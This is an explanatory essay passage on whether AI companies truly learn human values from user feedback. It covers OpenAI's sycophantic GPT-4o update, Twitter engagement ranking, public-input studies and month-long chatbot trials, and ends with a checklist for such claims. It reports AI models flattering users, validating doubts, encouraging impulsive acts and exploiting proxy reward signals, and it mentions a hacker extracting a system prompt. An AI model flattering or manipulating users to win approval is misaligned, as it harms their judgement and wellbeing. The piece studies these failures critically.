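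The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. A member of the team said it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against good offline evaluations and A/B results, and released the update.

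OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the update was a mistake. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

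The A/B tests correctly measured what the test users liked. They also measured whether users came back each day, which, by the argument about potato chips, is better evidence of benefit than long sessions. Daily return may still be better evidence over months, but people in a short test have little time to tire of flattery or to act on bad advice.

### Disagreement about the cause

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later it blamed the combination of changes and said user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people inside the company reached a simpler conclusion, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also presents the case as optimising for immediate satisfaction.

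The model's standing instructions may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reported a hacker's claim to have extracted them, including an instruction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. To learn how much each factor mattered, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with one change removed at a time.

The accounts also differ on how much warning OpenAI had. The company says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

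OpenAI also used its customers' preferences in ways other than ratings. The Wall Street Journal, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that ChatGPT showed users two answers to choose between millions of times a day, and that GPT-4o was popular largely because it was trained on their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing the choices in training could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because users liked the result. This is probably the closest any company has come to pooling preferences on the scale proposed, and the model did much better on the first test than on the second.

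### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of its updates. In its first statement, it had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

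The restored version was itself one of the updates that Altman said were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced it as the default in August 2025, was less validating. Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

But some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then took the demand for GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users adjust the warmth. When the company retired GPT-4o, a small group begged Altman to keep it. Their attachment is evidence of what they prefer, but it can't show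 whether the model was good for them.

Anthropic has instead used feedback to find test cases. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations where people asked what they should do in their own lives. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against an answer and 9% when they didn't.

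The company then wrote artificial relationship conversations containing the same kinds of pressure and trained new models on them, with another copy of Claude grading the answers against Anthropic's written principles. To test the new models, it had them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, taken from those that users had submitted with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships roughly half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that it can't credit the whole improvement to the new training data, because much else had changed between the two models. Training this way is safer than training on the ratings directly because it doesn't reward a model for being liked.

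### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Social media companies have faced the same problem for longer. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured how far two signals from the same people can diverge. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The algorithm chose these tweets by predicting replies, retweets and other engagement. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

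The effects below are differences, in standard deviations, between the tweets the algorithm chose and the newest tweets. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 moves a typical tweet from the 50th percentile to the 68th, and an effect of 0.06 moves it to the 52nd.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking by engagement |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
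| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants more like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. By that measure, users preferred it, but they said they wanted the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen without it. For tweets in general, users' stated preferences weakly agreed with the time they spent.

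Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it left out tweets by the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. A developer who replaced engagement with stated preferences might therefore give people a calmer feed that also reinforced what they already believed.

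When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and readers saw no more of their own side than before. That rule adds a value the researchers chose to the values users had stated. The ranking also drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so a company with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. Participants judged each tweet moments after reading it, so even their stated preferences were quick reactions rather than considered views.

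### Asking people directly

OpenAI's study of about 1,000 people is the clearest attempt to compare a company's rules with what the public says it wants. Judgments from a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec matched participants' judgments 80% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with each other. If two participants also agree 80% of the time, the Spec matches people about as well as they match one another. If they agree 95% of the time, the Spec is missing something. The model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than the Spec.

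OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec, and the company kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, and the automated method missed, that participants would want the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method can handle far more people, but its results depend on how the model interprets the Spec.

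As a result, OpenAI clarified its rules on political content aimed at a broad audience. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OpenAI did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular groups. It also never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. The participants all read English, and about a third lived in the United States, so they can't represent humanity as a whole.

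Anthropic interviewed far more people, in a less structured way, for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. It invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview during one week of December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude conducted the interviews, asking a set list of questions and adapting its follow-ups, and then sorted the answers into categories.

The largest group, 19%, mainly wanted help to do better work. Another 14% wanted personal growth or better wellbeing, 14% wanted help managing their lives, and 11% wanted more free time. The follow-up questions often changed the answer. For example, people who began by asking for automated email turned out to want more time with their families, which a log of clicks would not have shown.

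The concerns also conflict, so one complaint isn't enough to set a policy. About 11% of people worried that AI was too agreeable, while 12% worried that it was too restricted. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. One user in South Korea had talked to Claude instead of to a friend during a difficult period, lost the friend, and called it "a stupid choice". That user might well have given those conversations a thumbs-up at the time.

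These are the views of active users who agreed to an interview, so they are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks. The interview also asked about hopes before fears. In a separate Anthropic survey of the American public, including people who don't use AI, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Anthropic says the interviews reinforced work it was already doing and led it to plan a study of Claude's effects on wellbeing over time, but it doesn't name any change to Claude's behaviour that came from the interviews.

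### Following people over time

The fourth test requires comparing similar people who get different kinds of assistant. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotions or claiming to have had experiences.

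| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, whole month | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference (95% range −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations) |

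A reward model trained on first-session ratings would favour the relationship-seeking versions, and it would keep predicting new users' first-session ratings correctly. But it would overestimate how much people liked those versions after a month, and it would select for attachment without any gain in emotional health. The narrow range for emotional health means that any average benefit or harm was probably tiny. However, the trial can't show whether either style was better than no chatbot, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to either a month of conversations or the single conversation they used as a baseline.

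A control group matters because people change with repeated use whatever the developer does. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some models had memory of earlier sessions, some had a profile from a survey, and some had no information about the user. Repeated exposure caused most of the changes in how close people felt to the model and how competent and useful they found it. A company that introduced personalisation and compared its users before and after would have attributed these changes to personalisation. The study was also too short to show whether anyone's relationships improved.

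Without an experiment, cause and effect are hard to separate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

Later regrets provide more direct evidence, but only about the people who express them. *Who's in Charge?* found users who sent personal messages Claude had written for them and later came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The paper also tested a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model sometimes gave higher scores to answers more likely to weaken the user's own judgement, so including honesty in the criteria was not enough to remove the problem.

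Developers could collect delayed judgements routinely. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) proposes recommender systems that ask people a few days later which items were worthwhile, and occasionally interview them in more depth. A model would then learn to predict these rare judgements from more plentiful signals. Forethought acknowledges that people may misremember what helped them, and that a system may need to be good already before enough people will bother to give it this feedback. Developers would also need to check the predictions against new delayed judgements, or the assistant could learn to exploit the predictions, as Meta's did with hearts.

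### A checklist for claims to have learned human values

A company with evidence from only one test can still make a narrower claim. Meta can say that it learned which answers get hearts. To say that it has learned what people value, a company would need to answer all of these questions:

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Whose values are they? | Who took part and who didn't, by group, and the views of affected people who don't use the assistant |
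| What did the company try to estimate? | A definition written before the data came in, covering whether it means momentary choices, stated views or views on reflection |
| Does the estimate predict new signals? | Accuracy for later users, for small groups, and for assistants trained to score highly on it |
| Do other signals agree? | Comparisons with signals left out of training, including the cases where they conflict |
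| Do people say they want this? | A representative survey, the rate at which respondents agree with each other, and their opinion of the final rules |
| How did the company settle disagreements? | The weights or voting rule, and what minorities would get under a different one |
| Does the assistant act on the estimate? | Tests of the released assistant as well as the reward model |
| Are people better off? | A randomised comparison over months, with outcomes chosen in advance and separate results for vulnerable users |
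| Who may contest the result? | Outsiders' access to the data, their right to publish, and examples of objections that changed a decision |

The last question matters because every other row involves a judgement that the company could make in its own favour. It chooses the outcomes, the survey questions and when the trial ends. Publishing the Model Spec lets anyone object to OpenAI's rules, and releasing the data from its public-input study lets researchers reanalyse the rankings, but neither lets outsiders check how OpenAI weights its users' feedback in training.

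Anthropic went further in one respect in 2026, when it let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR choose their own research questions and analyse about 250,000 conversations through a tool that protects users' privacy. It kept the right to review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but not to suppress inconvenient findings. The accuracy review could still cause disputes. Anthropic also chose the partners, who have no power to delay a release. OpenAI's own testers lacked that power too in April 2025, when their assessment of HH contradicted the A/B tests and was correct.
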